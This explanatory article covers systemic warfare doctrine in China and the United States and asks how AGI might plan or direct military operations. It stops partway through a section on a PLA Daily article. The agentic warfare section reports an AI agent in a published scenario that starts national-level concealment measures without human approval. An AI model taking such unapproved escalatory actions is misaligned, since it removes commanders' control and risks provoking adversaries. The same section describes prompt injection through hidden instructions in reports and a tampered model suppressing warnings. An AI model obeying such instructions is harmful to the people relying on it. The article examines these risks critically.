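# Systemic warfare and artificial general intelligence in military planning

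## What systemic warfare, AGI and military planning mean

Systemic warfare is an umbrella term for ways of fighting that treat an armed force as a system of interdependent sensors, commanders, weapons and supplies. A side that fights this way tries to stop the enemy's system from functioning rather than defeat its units one at a time. No military has adopted a doctrine under that name, but the term covers several existing concepts, including the Chinese military's system destruction warfare and the American idea of mosaic warfare.

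Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Planning a campaign against a connected enemy is a hard cognitive task, so officers and analysts have begun to ask what would happen if AGI did the planning and directed many AI-enabled units at once.

### A force as a system

Analysts who think of a force this way describe it as nodes and links. A node is a part that does something, such as a radar. A link carries information, orders or supplies between nodes. A small air defence force might have four nodes. A radar crew detects an aircraft and reports its position to a command post. Officers there judge whether the aircraft is hostile and send an order to a missile battery. A supply depot sends the battery its missiles and fuel. Together the four make up an operational system, the linked parts with which a force fights.

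An attacker who destroys the command post leaves the other three nodes intact but nearly useless. The radar crew can see aircraft but can no longer report them, and the battery crew has missiles but no orders. Jamming the radio link to the battery has the same effect while it lasts. Bombing the depot works more slowly, because the battery can fight on until it runs out of missiles. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), a handbook for planners, gives an example of the same kind of dependence in a land force. A brigade with 200,000 gallons of fuel can manoeuvre for only 24 more hours, even if all its tanks work. Its staff should therefore request another 400,000 gallons and set a line beyond which the brigade will not advance if the fuel doesn't arrive.

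How much a loss matters depends on what can replace the missing part. If an air-defence battery has its own small radar and its crew has standing permission to fire, losing the command post weakens coordination (two batteries may shoot at the same aircraft) but does not end the defence. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2024) reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that pilots steered most drones in Ukraine remotely, so the drones depended completely on the communications link. Jamming can disable such a drone without damaging it. Software that lets the drone finish its attack alone removes this weakness, but it also removes the pilot's control over the end of the attack.

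A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. American planners commonly count six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the air defence example, the chain runs through the radar, the command post and the battery, and an enemy can break it at any of them.

### How a staff makes a plan

A commander's staff plans by a set routine. The American version, the military decision-making process, has seven steps. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a U.S. Army paper on large-scale combat, calls it the primary planning process for division staffs. Some steps are mainly search, some are mainly prediction, and some are judgements about what the force is trying to achieve and what it will sacrifice to achieve it. This matters for AI because a machine can be very good at search or prediction without having the authority to make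 those judgements.

The process begins when a headquarters receives a mission. The staff works out how much time it has, keeps about a third and leaves the rest for subordinate units to make their own plans. In the next step, mission analysis, officers read the higher headquarters' order to identify stated and implied tasks, while the intelligence section studies the terrain, the weather and the enemy. Most of this is prediction, such as where tanks could cross a river or what the enemy will probably do, but deciding which tasks are essential is a judgement.

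The third step, developing courses of action, is a search through candidate plans, and the number of possible plans grows very fast as units and options are added. Suppose a commander has five battalions, three roads and four possible start times. Each battalion then has 12 possible assignments, so the five together have 12⁵, or 248,832, even without counting artillery. Nearly all of these are foolish, and experienced planners never consider them. Staffs typically weigh two or three because they lack the time and people for more, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025).

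The staff then tests each candidate plan, often by wargaming it. One officer moves the friendly force, an intelligence officer plays the enemy and tries to win, and the friendly side responds. Wargaming is a form of prediction, and people do it slowly. The U.S. Army allows 30 to 45 minutes to set the scene, another 30 to 45 for the first turn, and 30 for each turn after that. Three hours is enough for four or five turns of a single plan. A brigade's turn usually covers six to eight hours, so those turns cover 24 to 40 hours of fighting against one version of the enemy.

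Comparing the candidates looks like arithmetic, but the arithmetic hides a choice. Suppose plan A burns one gallon of fuel less than plan B and costs fifty more lives. Ranked on fuel, A comes first; ranked on casualties, B does. Add the ranks and the plans tie. The Army warns its planners about this: simple ranking can make one gallon of fuel equal to one casualty. An alternative in the same handbook gives the worst plan on each criterion 0 and the best 100, and places the others in proportion:

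score = 100 × (result − worst result) / (best result − worst result)

With three or more plans, this preserves some of the distances between them. With two plans it changes nothing, because on each criterion one plan gets 100 and the other gets 0. The commander has to break the tie by deciding that lives should weigh more than fuel, because no formula supplies that weight.

In the sixth step, the commander picks a plan, changes one or rejects them all, and states how much risk is acceptable. These are judgements about aims. The commander must get the higher headquarters' approval before taking a risk that could ruin its mission. Finally, the staff writes the orders and checks them for contradictions.

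Staffs begin revising a plan almost at once. In Harrell's account, one group of officers controls the current fight, another prepares the next and a third plans the one after that. A properly manned planning group needs about two days to complete all the steps. Staffs also write some revisions in advance, as rules. In one of the Army's examples, if the enemy breaks through a certain line and the 1st Battalion is down to 60 percent of its combat power, the commander commits the reserve. Software could apply that rule instantly, but recognizing that the battle has made it pointless requires reassessing the situation and the purpose of the operation.

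AI could most obviously help with search and prediction, which staffs don't have enough time to do fully. But a search needs a way to score plans, and someone has to judge what the score should count. A plan from COA-GPT, an experimental planner at the U.S. Army's research laboratory, gains ten points when it destroys an enemy unit or takes key ground and loses ten when a friendly unit is lost or retreats. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, objects that such a score leaves out civilians, the enemy's will to fight and anything that happens after the battle. He compares it to the body count that American officials used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units there inflated the numbers to please their superiors, and in a later survey only 2 percent of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure. Richer scores could answer part of this objection, but designers would still have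 to decide how much each item is worth.

### Intent, delegation and the loop

Commanders have long told subordinates what an operation is for so that they can adapt if the plan fails. The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and of the situation that should exist when it ends. According to the U.S. Army's command doctrine, *ADP 6-0* (2019), an intent longer than a brief paragraph is "probably too long", and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Under mission command, which relies on this intent, superiors set the aims and let subordinates choose how to achieve them. The Army traces this approach partly to Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian chief of staff, who held that no plan survives with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Its American model is Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman in April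 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army in front of him and damage the enemy's war resources, and left him free to do it "in your own way".

A few sentences were enough because Sherman already knew much that Grant did not write down. The U.S. Army lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the conditions of mission command, and soldiers acquire these over years of training together. One of the hardest questions about using AI in command is whether an AI system can understand a commander's intent as Sherman did, including its unstated limits. Commanders also do not always delegate so freely. A river crossing under fire calls for much tighter control than a pursuit because many units must act in sequence.

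Human control over a machine is usually described by a person's place in a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a person in the loop, a missile battery fires only after someone approves the shot. With a person on the loop, the battery fires by itself unless someone stops it. With people out of the loop, nobody has a part once the system is running. Which label applies depends on the decision. An officer may approve a plan in the morning, and so be in the loop for the plan, while software picks each target in the afternoon. The pressure to reduce human control comes largely from speed. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre describes a possible "singularity" in warfare, a point at which machines change tactics faster than people can follow.

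### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). People who use the term have never agreed on a test for whether a system is an AGI.

A definition close to military concerns comes from the U.S. Senate bill *S. 2604* (2025), which described AGI as AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Other definitions use a different human standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory. Surveys of experts have often used a related idea, "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*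 (2026) defines as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* scheme has no single threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the scheme rates how well a system performs and how broad its abilities are, and treats autonomy separately. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a rival scale with five degrees of breadth, where the DeepMind scheme has only "narrow" and "general".

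*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ enormously, there is no agreed list of tasks to judge by, and a person with a computer can do more than a person without one. That is a good reason to distrust any announced date for AGI, though a rough term can still be useful for planning.

These differences matter in war. A typical adult would make a poor general, so a system could pass a "typical person" test and still plan worse than a trained staff. A narrow system could plan air raids superbly without being AGI. Because autonomy is a separate matter, an AGI might only answer questions. Its military importance could also come more from numbers than from brilliance. In the testimony *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), an analyst at the research organization RAND, asked senators to imagine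 a laboratory that could produce, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 percent of people.

Official U.S. language does little to clarify what AGI means. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that the government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence law, requires a Pentagon committee to prepare for AI that approaches or achieves AGI, but does not define AGI. The committee must also study how people could override such systems and keep oversight of mission command, and must report by 31 January 2027.

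The systems that exist in late 2026 are AI agents. An agent pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, with limited supervision. Commercial agents now write and test software, search large bodies of documents and work for hours on one task, alone or in teams. They still make errors that people have to catch. The Pentagon has given most of its workforce access to AI, though few of the people who use it plan battles. Up to two million people a week use the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* (September 2026).

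### Adviser, coordinator, commander

Arguments about military AI often conflate three jobs that a machine might do. An adviser drafts courses of action and predicts how they will go, but leaves the choice to officers. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, mostly treats AI as an adviser, proposing smaller staffs in which AI agents combine intelligence and recommend actions. A coordinator takes aims that people have set and divides the work among units, deciding for example which battery fires at which aircraft and who takes over when one battery is lost. A commander decides what the force is for, including which city to defend, how many losses to accept in defending it, and when to stop.

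Evidence about how well a system does one job is weak evidence about how well it will do another. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about kinds of machines in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They separate decision-support software from autonomous weapons, swarms and logistics systems, and argue that a criticism of one kind may not apply to another. If a swarm of drones reassigns targets well, that shows it can coordinate, but not whether it should have attacked.

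In practice, the jobs of adviser, coordinator and commander can merge. Wood and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, among the known problems of decision support. An officer with two minutes to approve a single plan is formally still the commander, but the machine adviser has made most of the decision. A machine coordinator given a vague intent must likewise decide questions of aim that the commander left open. Army doctrine lets commanders delegate authority but not responsibility. Under that rule, a machine might hold a good deal of authority, but a person would still have to answer for what it did.

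### Why the evidence is indirect

No military has used AGI to plan or direct a war. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (January 2026) says researchers are still in the early stages of understanding how even existing AI will change fighting. Predictions about an AGI-run war therefore have to rely on partial parallels: doctrine, written scenarios, past campaigns, mathematical models, wargames, laboratory experiments, current military AI and theories of deterrence.

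Each comparison leaves a gap between the evidence and an AGI commander in a real war. For example, a language model that plans a good brigade attack in a simulator has succeeded as an adviser, at one level of command, against an enemy that a programmer wrote. To conclude that an AGI could command in a real war, one must assume that the skill carries over to larger forces, to an enemy who adapts and to decisions about aims. Secrecy widens the gap. Wood and colleagues could not find full public details for many military systems, and they had to infer the likely uses of AI in the most secret ones from what was already known.

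## How Chinese and American doctrine describes war between systems

Militaries write down how they expect to fight so that they can train officers, design forces and justify budgets. These texts are good evidence of what their authors intend and assume, but poor evidence of what a force can do, since an officer can describe a network that nobody has built. The Chinese and American texts differ in official standing. System destruction warfare appears in Chinese military textbooks and official defence papers. Mosaic warfare began at a Pentagon research agency, and one promoter of agentic warfare is a company that sells software for it.

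### System destruction warfare

Chinese officers formed the idea of war between systems largely by watching the United States fight. In the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo War of 1999, American-led coalitions won without having to annihilate the opposing army. Yugoslavia's troops survived the Kosovo War fairly intact, but the coalition had paralysed the system they depended on. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a study for RAND, uses Chinese textbooks, journals and newspapers to trace how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, then changed its account of war.

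PLA authors call modern war "systems confrontation", a contest between two operational systems rather than just between two armies. System destruction warfare is their theory of how to win it. The PLA would paralyse the enemy's system, through physical strikes or through means such as jamming and cyberattack, while keeping its own running. In this theory, an enemy whose system no longer functions "loses the will and ability to resist". Troops without data or orders probably fight badly, but losing the will to fight is a psychological effect that paralysis alone doesn't guarantee.

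The PLA's own operational system usually has five parts:

- The command system consists of commanders, their command posts and the networks that inform them.
- The firepower strike system consists of forces that attack on land, at sea, in the air and in space, along with missile units.
- The information confrontation system attacks the enemy's information and defends China's.
- The reconnaissance intelligence system watches from satellites, aircraft, ships and the ground.
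- The support system supplies and repairs the force and runs its communications.

Some Chinese authors divide the system into four parts and others into seven, but the parts cover much the same functions. Most of the system does not exist in peacetime. Commanders assemble it for a particular campaign, such as a blockade or a defence against air raids, and rearrange it as the fighting changes. PLA authors write 1 + 1 > 2 to mean that linked units should achieve more together than apart. They write 1 + 1 < 2 for a system that has lost an important part, and that formula applies to their own force as much as to the enemy's.

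PLA authors name four kinds of target. Engstrom lists them in rough order of importance, though the PLA still debates the ranking. The small air defence force described earlier illustrates the differences between them.

An attack on information flow cuts the data links, which isolates the radar and the battery without destroying them. An attack on essential elements removes an ability the system needs, such as reconnaissance or command, perhaps by feeding the radar false signals. An attack on the operational architecture targets the physical nodes and networks. It requires the most weapons because it takes many accurate strikes across a wide area. Finally, an attack on timing disrupts the cycle of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation. If the PLA destroys the missile battery just before its order to fire arrives, the officers at the command post must notice the loss, find another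 battery and begin the cycle again, and by then the aircraft may have gone.

Before any of this, planners have to work out each target's "degree of influence" on the whole system and find the bottlenecks. This may be the hardest step, because an outsider seldom knows how an enemy's network is connected, and a link that looks vital may have a backup. It is also a problem of search and prediction, so a very capable AI could help if it had good intelligence about the network.

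Engstrom warned that much of the design was aspirational. For example, Chinese authors had included missile-warning satellites before China had any. He could also read only what the PLA published, so he may have missed both secret advances and secret doubts. Wuthnow (2026) judged in *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA*, a briefing at the U.S. National Defense University, that the ideas, organization and technology were in place by June 2026. But the PLA has not yet had to make them work together in a war.

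The same briefing names multi-domain precision warfare as a new core operational concept of the PLA. Wuthnow treats it as closely tied to system destruction warfare, carried out with conventional precision weapons. He also describes a related idea, "multi-domain integrated joint ops", which adds big data and AI. A force would use these to assess the enemy's operational system and choose targets within it, then strike from several domains, such as the air, the sea and cyberspace. Software would thus help to assess each target's influence, a task the older texts left to staff officers.

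### Intelligentized warfare

In 2020 Xi Jinping, China's leader, summed up the PLA's modernization as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain how these stages build on one another. Mechanization gives the force modern weapons in large numbers. Informatization connects those weapons and collects data from them. This produces more data than people can handle, so intelligentization uses AI to manage the data, speed up decisions and automate some of the weapons. In practice the stages overlap. When Engstrom wrote, the PLA was building its networks while admitting that it had not finished mechanizing.

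A January 2025 article in the official newspaper *PLA Daily* illustrates the goal. Gao and Chen, who serve in an air defence brigade, propose that a headquarters stop assigning each target to a particular unit in advance. Instead, it would publish a live list of targets, much as a ride-hailing company posts trips. Software would estimate how well each available weapon could hit each target and what damage it would do. It would then assign the jobs, link the weapons and complete the kill chain on its own. People could still decide what goes on the list, but they would have little to do after that.

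Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries published between January 2024 and July 2025. They drew on 16 journals in which PLA researchers publish, not all of them military, and had only the abstracts of some articles. The review is therefore a good guide to what these researchers are working on, but a weaker guide to what Chinese units use. It found four themes in the work on kill chains.

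The largest body of work puts AI into separate steps of the chain. Researchers train software to detect small targets, recognize radar jamming, track ships and plan missile trajectories. One group tries to predict the purpose of an approaching drone, so that defenders don't waste missiles on a decoy. Other researchers work on combining information from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, because a commander whose intelligence systems operate separately never sees the whole situation. A third line of research is on how machines can work together, especially in swarms, to avoid collisions, keep formation and divide up targets. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology expect unmanned groups to become the "main actors" in war. The last theme is data transmission, including problems of bandwidth, delay and interference. The other three themes depend on it, and the number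 of articles about it suggests that the PLA has not solved these problems.

Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of two of the most ambitious goals, faster decision cycles and cooperation among many AI agents, and no published results from use. They cite a January 2026 report on Chinese state television in which university researchers tested swarm software on real drones, with one operator controlling more than 200. This is some evidence of progress, though a televised test shows little about how the swarm would cope with jamming. In the most convincing reports of present use, local army, navy and air force units say they use AI for the more mundane task of managing warehouses.

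### What Chinese authors worry about

PLA authors are fairly frank about their difficulties, including a lack of realistic data. Underwater sensors collect little, records of complex air combat are scarce, and China has not fought a large war since 1979. Researchers suggest using simulated data or models that need fewer examples. But a model trained on simulated battles learns the simulator's assumptions, including any false ones about the enemy.

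The PLA's officers are another difficulty. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", its phrase for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or manage surprises. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may turn to advanced AI to make up for these failings. That could work for routine tasks, but in difficult ones an officer who cannot judge a situation is also badly placed to notice when the AI's assessment is wrong.

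Chinese authors also expect AI to create new weak points. An enemy could hide a backdoor in the software, bomb the computing centres or power plants it relies on, or feed it false signals and maps. Even without interference, commanders might end up in an "information cocoon", seeing only the explanations the software selects. They could also miss errors that no human would make, because nobody would think to look for them. Two authors conclude that AI may "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it.

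Wang and colleagues found little in this literature about the risks of escalation, AI that acts outside human control, political instability or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Shi Haiming and co-authors at the National University of Defense Technology are a partial exception. They warn of an arms race and a lower threshold for military intervention, but their example is an unnamed "hegemonic country", so they appear to be concerned about another country's weapons.

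PLA researchers may be publicly silent about these risks because they do not care about them, do not see them, discuss them only in classified journals, or consider them a matter for civilians, some of whom do write about them in China. The lack of articles in open journals is therefore weak evidence that the PLA ignores escalation. If it does, the gap is serious, because software that completes a kill chain in seconds removes the pause in which a commander could call off the strike. None of the work in the review requires AGI, but *PLA Daily* has run an article on AGI, which the next section covers.

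### Mosaic and decision-centric warfare

American planners worry instead about their military's reliance on a small number of expensive units that do many jobs, such as destroyers, fighter aircraft and large brigades. These units are hard to replace, easy to find and slow to update. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) point out in *Mosaic Warfare* that the F-22 fighter took about 30 years to develop, during which Russia produced six generations of the air defences it was meant to face. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, published the study with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon research agency behind the mosaic concept.

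The proposal is to break some of these large units into smaller ones that each do one or two things and can be recombined during a battle, like tiles in a mosaic. A frigate with several unmanned vessels might replace three destroyers, and one fighter directing a group of missiles and drones might replace a pair of fighters. A drone first used as a sensor could later the same day serve as a decoy or relay messages.

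Spreading sensors, command and weapons across a network can make a force harder to disable. Three destroyers that cannot share data, each with its own radar, command centre and missiles, can run three kill chains. If the enemy knocks out the radar on one, the command centre on another and the missiles on the third, no chain is left. If nine small vessels carry one of these parts each, and any vessel can work with any other, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible chains. The same three losses still leave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. These are alternative routes to a strike, not eight separate strikes, since only two vessels still carry missiles. However, the network depends on its communication links. If the enemy jams them all, the nine vessels can complete no chain, while three undamaged destroyers could still complete three.

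Mosaic warfare is one version of what Clark and colleagues call decision-centric warfare. It aims to make better and faster decisions than the enemy and to damage the enemy's ability to decide, with less emphasis on destroying forces. The attacker creates several dilemmas at once, so that escaping one makes another worse. The study draws on the American strategist John Boyd, who described decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Satellites and cheap sensors make it almost impossible to stop an enemy from observing. But an enemy who sees forty small vessels may still not know which are armed, which are decoys or what they are about to do.

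Clark and colleagues contrast this with network-centric warfare, an American idea from the 1990s in which a senior commander sees the whole theatre and can communicate with every unit. They expect jamming to make that impossible against China or Russia. In their scheme, command follows communications, so that an officer commands the units that he or she can still reach and needs for the task. Human command and machine control are then divided as follows:

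1. The commander decides on an approach that fits the superior's intent, sets tasks and enters an estimate of the enemy's strength.
2. Software identifies the units that are in contact and keeps their number manageable.
3. The commander chooses which of those units to make available.
4. The units "bid" for tasks, with bids that reflect such things as distance, speed and condition.
5. Software combines the best bids into a course of action, which the commander reviews before issuing orders.

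The Army relies on mission command when communications fail, but Clark and colleagues think this is not enough. A junior officer who loses contact with headquarters also loses its planning staff, and may fall back on standard tactics that an enemy can predict. The software is meant to do the missing staff's work. It would therefore both advise and coordinate, and the officer would have few people to check its output with. Clark and colleagues expect commanders to examine its recommendations closely at first and to accept them more readily as it builds a good record.

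The Hudson Institute, another Washington research organization, calls the goal an "optionality advantage," meaning more usable options for one's own side and fewer for the enemy. Planners usually pick the course of action most likely to succeed and assign the units it doesn't require to other tasks. Under an optionality strategy, a commander delays for as long as possible any choice that would rule out alternatives. This protects against surprise, but a unit held back to keep an option open can't do another job, and the institute says little about how a commander would know when waiting has become worse than committing. It also warns that if software learns from the enemy's reactions without supervision, the enemy can stage feints and retreats to teach the software tactics that would actually fail.

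The concept also depends on solving ordinary engineering problems. The American services use many incompatible communications standards. Small vessels and drones carry less fuel than destroyers and have no crew to repair them. For these reasons, Clark and colleagues would keep most large crewed units, which they consider better for long patrols and for reassuring allies. They estimate that about $100 billion in procurement spending through 2035 would buy a militarily significant mosaic force. They also tested the idea in wargames, which a later section examines.

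### Agentic warfare

In agentic warfare, software does more of the military staff's thinking. Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) gave an early description of the idea in *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* They imagine separate AI agents for intelligence, logistics and planning that test one another's ideas overnight and give officers recommended changes to the war plan in the morning.

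In today's headquarters, people do most of the interpreting and planning, with help from software. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) proposes that agents produce the first draft of what is happening and how to respond, while people "set intent, apply judgment, and own the risk". The paper describes two uses. In alerting, an agent that notices something odd in one sensor's data would point a better camera at the spot before alerting an officer. In planning, where a plan for a whole theatre can now take up to two years and even small changes can take months, agents would simulate many possible battles and present the most promising options.

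Scale AI argues that people must move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", because they cannot approve each shot against a hypersonic missile or a swarm of a thousand drones. Where communications fail completely, some machines would have to operate with no person involved. Scale AI would give machines more freedom over actions that are urgent, tightly limited or easy to reverse, but it expects strikes in cities and escalatory actions to need a direct human decision. This division is sensible for the extremes, but the paper does not settle the harder cases in between.

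Scale AI has an interest in the conclusion because it sells such systems and holds a Pentagon contract for Thunderforge, a prototype planning system. In its paper, the company urges the Pentagon and Congress to turn successful prototypes into permanently funded programmes. Tadross and Strohmeyer, who wrote the earlier article with a third author, disclose that they are executives at the company. The evidence falls well short of the claim that the first country to adopt agents fully will shape the century, though the company's interest does not make the argument wrong. Scale AI itself recommends that the Pentagon pit staffs with agents against staffs without them to learn what the advantages are.

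The company is more specific about how its systems could fail. An enemy could hide instructions in a report or web page that an agent reads, and the agent might follow them because language models do not reliably separate information from commands. Someone could tamper with a model before the military receives it, or decoys could mislead it on the battlefield. A compromised agent might suppress a warning or recommend a plausible but wrong plan, and hurried officers might approve it. They cannot rely on the agent's explanation either, because a convincing account can conceal a mistake.

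Testing can show when AI software is reliable. In 2020, a Pentagon AI office tested software that looked for intruders in security camera footage. It did at least as well as human guards in bright daylight or full darkness, but much worse at dawn and dusk. The office could therefore advise bases to halve the number of guards on watch by day and night and use the full number at twilight. War plans are harder to test because they involve far more conditions than a security camera does, and a thinking enemy will look for the ones the testers missed.

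Promises of human oversight also leave room for machines to act first. Jensen and colleagues open with an imagined scene in which an agent detects that iron, copper and coal prices resemble those before Japan's attack on Port Arthur in 1904. The intelligence agent finds the evidence inconclusive, but the planning agent still alerts human planners and, at the same time, prompts other agents to begin national-level measures to conceal American operations. Nobody in the story approves that last step, yet Jensen and colleagues present the story as an example of success. An adversary who detected the measures might mistake them for preparations to attack.

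### The concepts compared

| Concept | What is attacked | What coordinates | Where people decide | What must work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System destruction warfare | The enemy's information flow, essential abilities, physical nodes and timing | A command system connected to the rest of the force by information networks | Commanders assemble the force and choose targets | Knowledge of the enemy's bottlenecks, and networks that survive |
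| Multi-domain precision warfare | Key points in the enemy's operational system | Joint headquarters, helped by data analysis and AI | Commanders direct strikes on targets that AI helps to find | Accurate targeting data and precision weapons |
| Intelligentized warfare | The same kinds of target, at greater speed | AI that merges data, assigns weapons and steers swarms | Authors differ, and some let software complete the kill chain | Realistic data, good communications and officers who can question AI |
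| Mosaic warfare | The enemy's ability to understand events and respond | Software that combines small units | Commanders set tasks, choose available forces and review plans | Compatible communications, enough small units and sound software |
| Agentic warfare | The enemy's ability to keep up with decisions | Teams of AI agents | People set intent and make the main decisions, but only supervise the fastest actions | Reliable agents that an enemy cannot easily deceive |

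The two countries' ideas have much in common. The Hudson Institute even classes system destruction warfare as a decision-centric concept. Chinese and American writers expect the side with better information and faster decisions to win, and both see AI as the way to gain both advantages. This agreement is evidence that each military would probably first ask an AGI to find targets, assign weapons and revise plans. It does not independently confirm the theory, because the two sides study each other. PLA officers learned from American campaigns, Clark and colleagues designed mosaic forces partly to beat the PLA, and Scale AI cites China's progress as a reason to buy agents.

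Chinese and American doctrine probably differ less on flexibility than some accounts suggest, since on paper both sides want it. Clark and colleagues describe the PLA's approach as relatively inflexible, with the links between units fixed in advance, but the Chinese texts that Engstrom read call for commanders to keep rearranging the system during a war.

Whether the two militaries could achieve what their concepts describe depends on command habits that the concepts do not change. Wuthnow describes a Chinese high command that micromanages and a system of party committees that requires units to reach decisions by consensus. Only 18 percent of senior Chinese officers had served in both a regional headquarters and a central department during the previous decade. He counts mission command among the American advantages. Clark and colleagues want to give junior commanders software that does the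 work of a staff, which shows that they are less confident in mission command.

All five concepts also depend on communications that the other side plans to attack. In a war between two such forces, both would probably lose many of their links early. A decision system that still works when half its messages fail to arrive might then matter more than the one that is fastest under perfect conditions.

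## How writers imagine a war run by AGI-level systems

Most writing on military AI does not cover AGI. For example, a special journal issue on AI and the decision to go to war, edited by Erskine and Miller (2026), is limited to existing technologies. Only a few authors write about war on the assumption that AGI exists. James Lacey, a professor at the U.S. Marine Corps War College, describes the opening battles of an AGI war in *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), an essay in Small Wars Journal. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, of China's National Defense University, ask how AGI would change war in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025). The military theorist Ben Zweibelson imagines rival AGIs fighting wars that people could not follow.

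A scenario can show that a chain of events is possible and what would have to be true for it to happen, but not that it is likely. Extra detail usually makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a story has five steps, and each is 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a one in three chance of coming true (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

These authors know that their scenarios sound like science fiction, and they defend them with historical examples. Lacey points to Jan Bloch, who predicted trench warfare and mass slaughter around 1900 while military professionals derided him. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, recalls that a *New York Times* article put powered flight millions of years away just weeks before the Wright brothers flew. These examples show that sceptics can be very wrong, but both concern ideas that succeeded. Rong and Hu mention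 that the high hopes many countries once had for cyberweapons now look exaggerated. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Anthony King's *AI, Automation, and War* makes a similar point about Ukraine, where AI-aided cyberattacks have disrupted both sides without destroying the military power of either.

### Lacey's scenario

Lacey claims that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements of wars after 2030, and that any military that keeps people in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose. He defines AGI as models that perform every cognitive task at least as well as people do and keep improving themselves without human help.

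Long before the war, officers and AI systems start writing a commander's intent together, which Lacey expects to run to tens of thousands of pages. The AI tests thousands of variations in simulation and gives the most promising to the staff, who keep the document up to date as weapons and enemies change. Once the fighting begins, this intent is the only order the commander gives the system.

Lacey wants people to decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war. But he would let military systems defend themselves without permission if the enemy attacks first. He doesn't explain how a system would tell a real attack from a false alarm, or where defence would end. This matters because his systems launch massive attacks on the enemy's networks within seconds of a war starting.

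In those first seconds, millions of AI agents take part in a battle that is mostly invisible to people. They protect their own side's data systems, exploit known weaknesses in enemy systems and search for new ones. They close corrupted nodes and reroute traffic around them. Satellites defend themselves, attack enemy satellites and rearrange themselves to support the plan.

Thousands of swarms follow, each with thousands of drones, in the air, on land and at sea. Some of the first drones are sent only to be shot down while reporting what hit them and where it came from. Others wait for brief opportunities. After the enemy has destroyed a few million drones, a second wave of a few million attacks the most valuable targets, using what the first wave reported. Supporting swarms blind enemy sensors, check the damage and open corridors for missiles and aircraft.

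The two waves together could use up most of Ukraine's current annual drone production, which Lacey puts at eight million. He argues that American industry, once geared for war, could produce hundreds of millions. But the scenario requires the drones to be in place on the first day, before any wartime factory could deliver them.

Command agents direct the battle at several levels. Some run on distant computers, and others travel with the swarms in case communications fail. Each acts within the intent and its own authority, and a higher agent can override it. Lacey gives the example of a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets. If it loses 1,000 drones attacking the first target, a tactical agent can reassign some of the other 9,000. If the enemy destroys the whole swarm, a higher agent can send drones from elsewhere. If losses in the Taiwan Strait become too heavy, operational agents may bring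 in forces from other regions, or give up operations in the strait and look for better opportunities.

These decisions differ greatly in kind, although they all move forces around. Suppose there are ten targets, each needing 1,000 drones, and the first attack fails and uses up 1,000 of the 10,000 available. The remaining 9,000 are enough for only nine targets, so the tactical agent has to drop one, which it could choose from a ranked list. Giving up the Taiwan Strait, however, could mean abandoning the purpose of the war. An agent that does this is commanding and no longer just coordinating, even if a clause in a very long document allows it.

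Between phases of the battle, Lacey's systems also work out which methods succeeded, compare huge numbers of alternatives and rewrite their own software. Lacey thinks that they could be ten times better at fighting after a day, and that the side whose AGI improves faster may win.

Lacey begins by saying that his claims require AGI. He later argues that the lack of AGI would make little difference, because the U.S. military has enough recorded exercises and simulations to train an AI that would match AGI in warfare, though not in other fields. That is a separate prediction that needs its own evidence, since an AI trained on exercises also learns the false assumptions about the enemy in those exercises.

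### The PLA Daily article

Rong and Hu published their article in *PLA Daily* in January 2025. Hu was a major general and the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They share some of Lacey's premises but are much less sure what follows from them. Like Lacey, they expect AGI to react much faster than people, speed up scientific progress and give autonomous weapons an advantage in attack.

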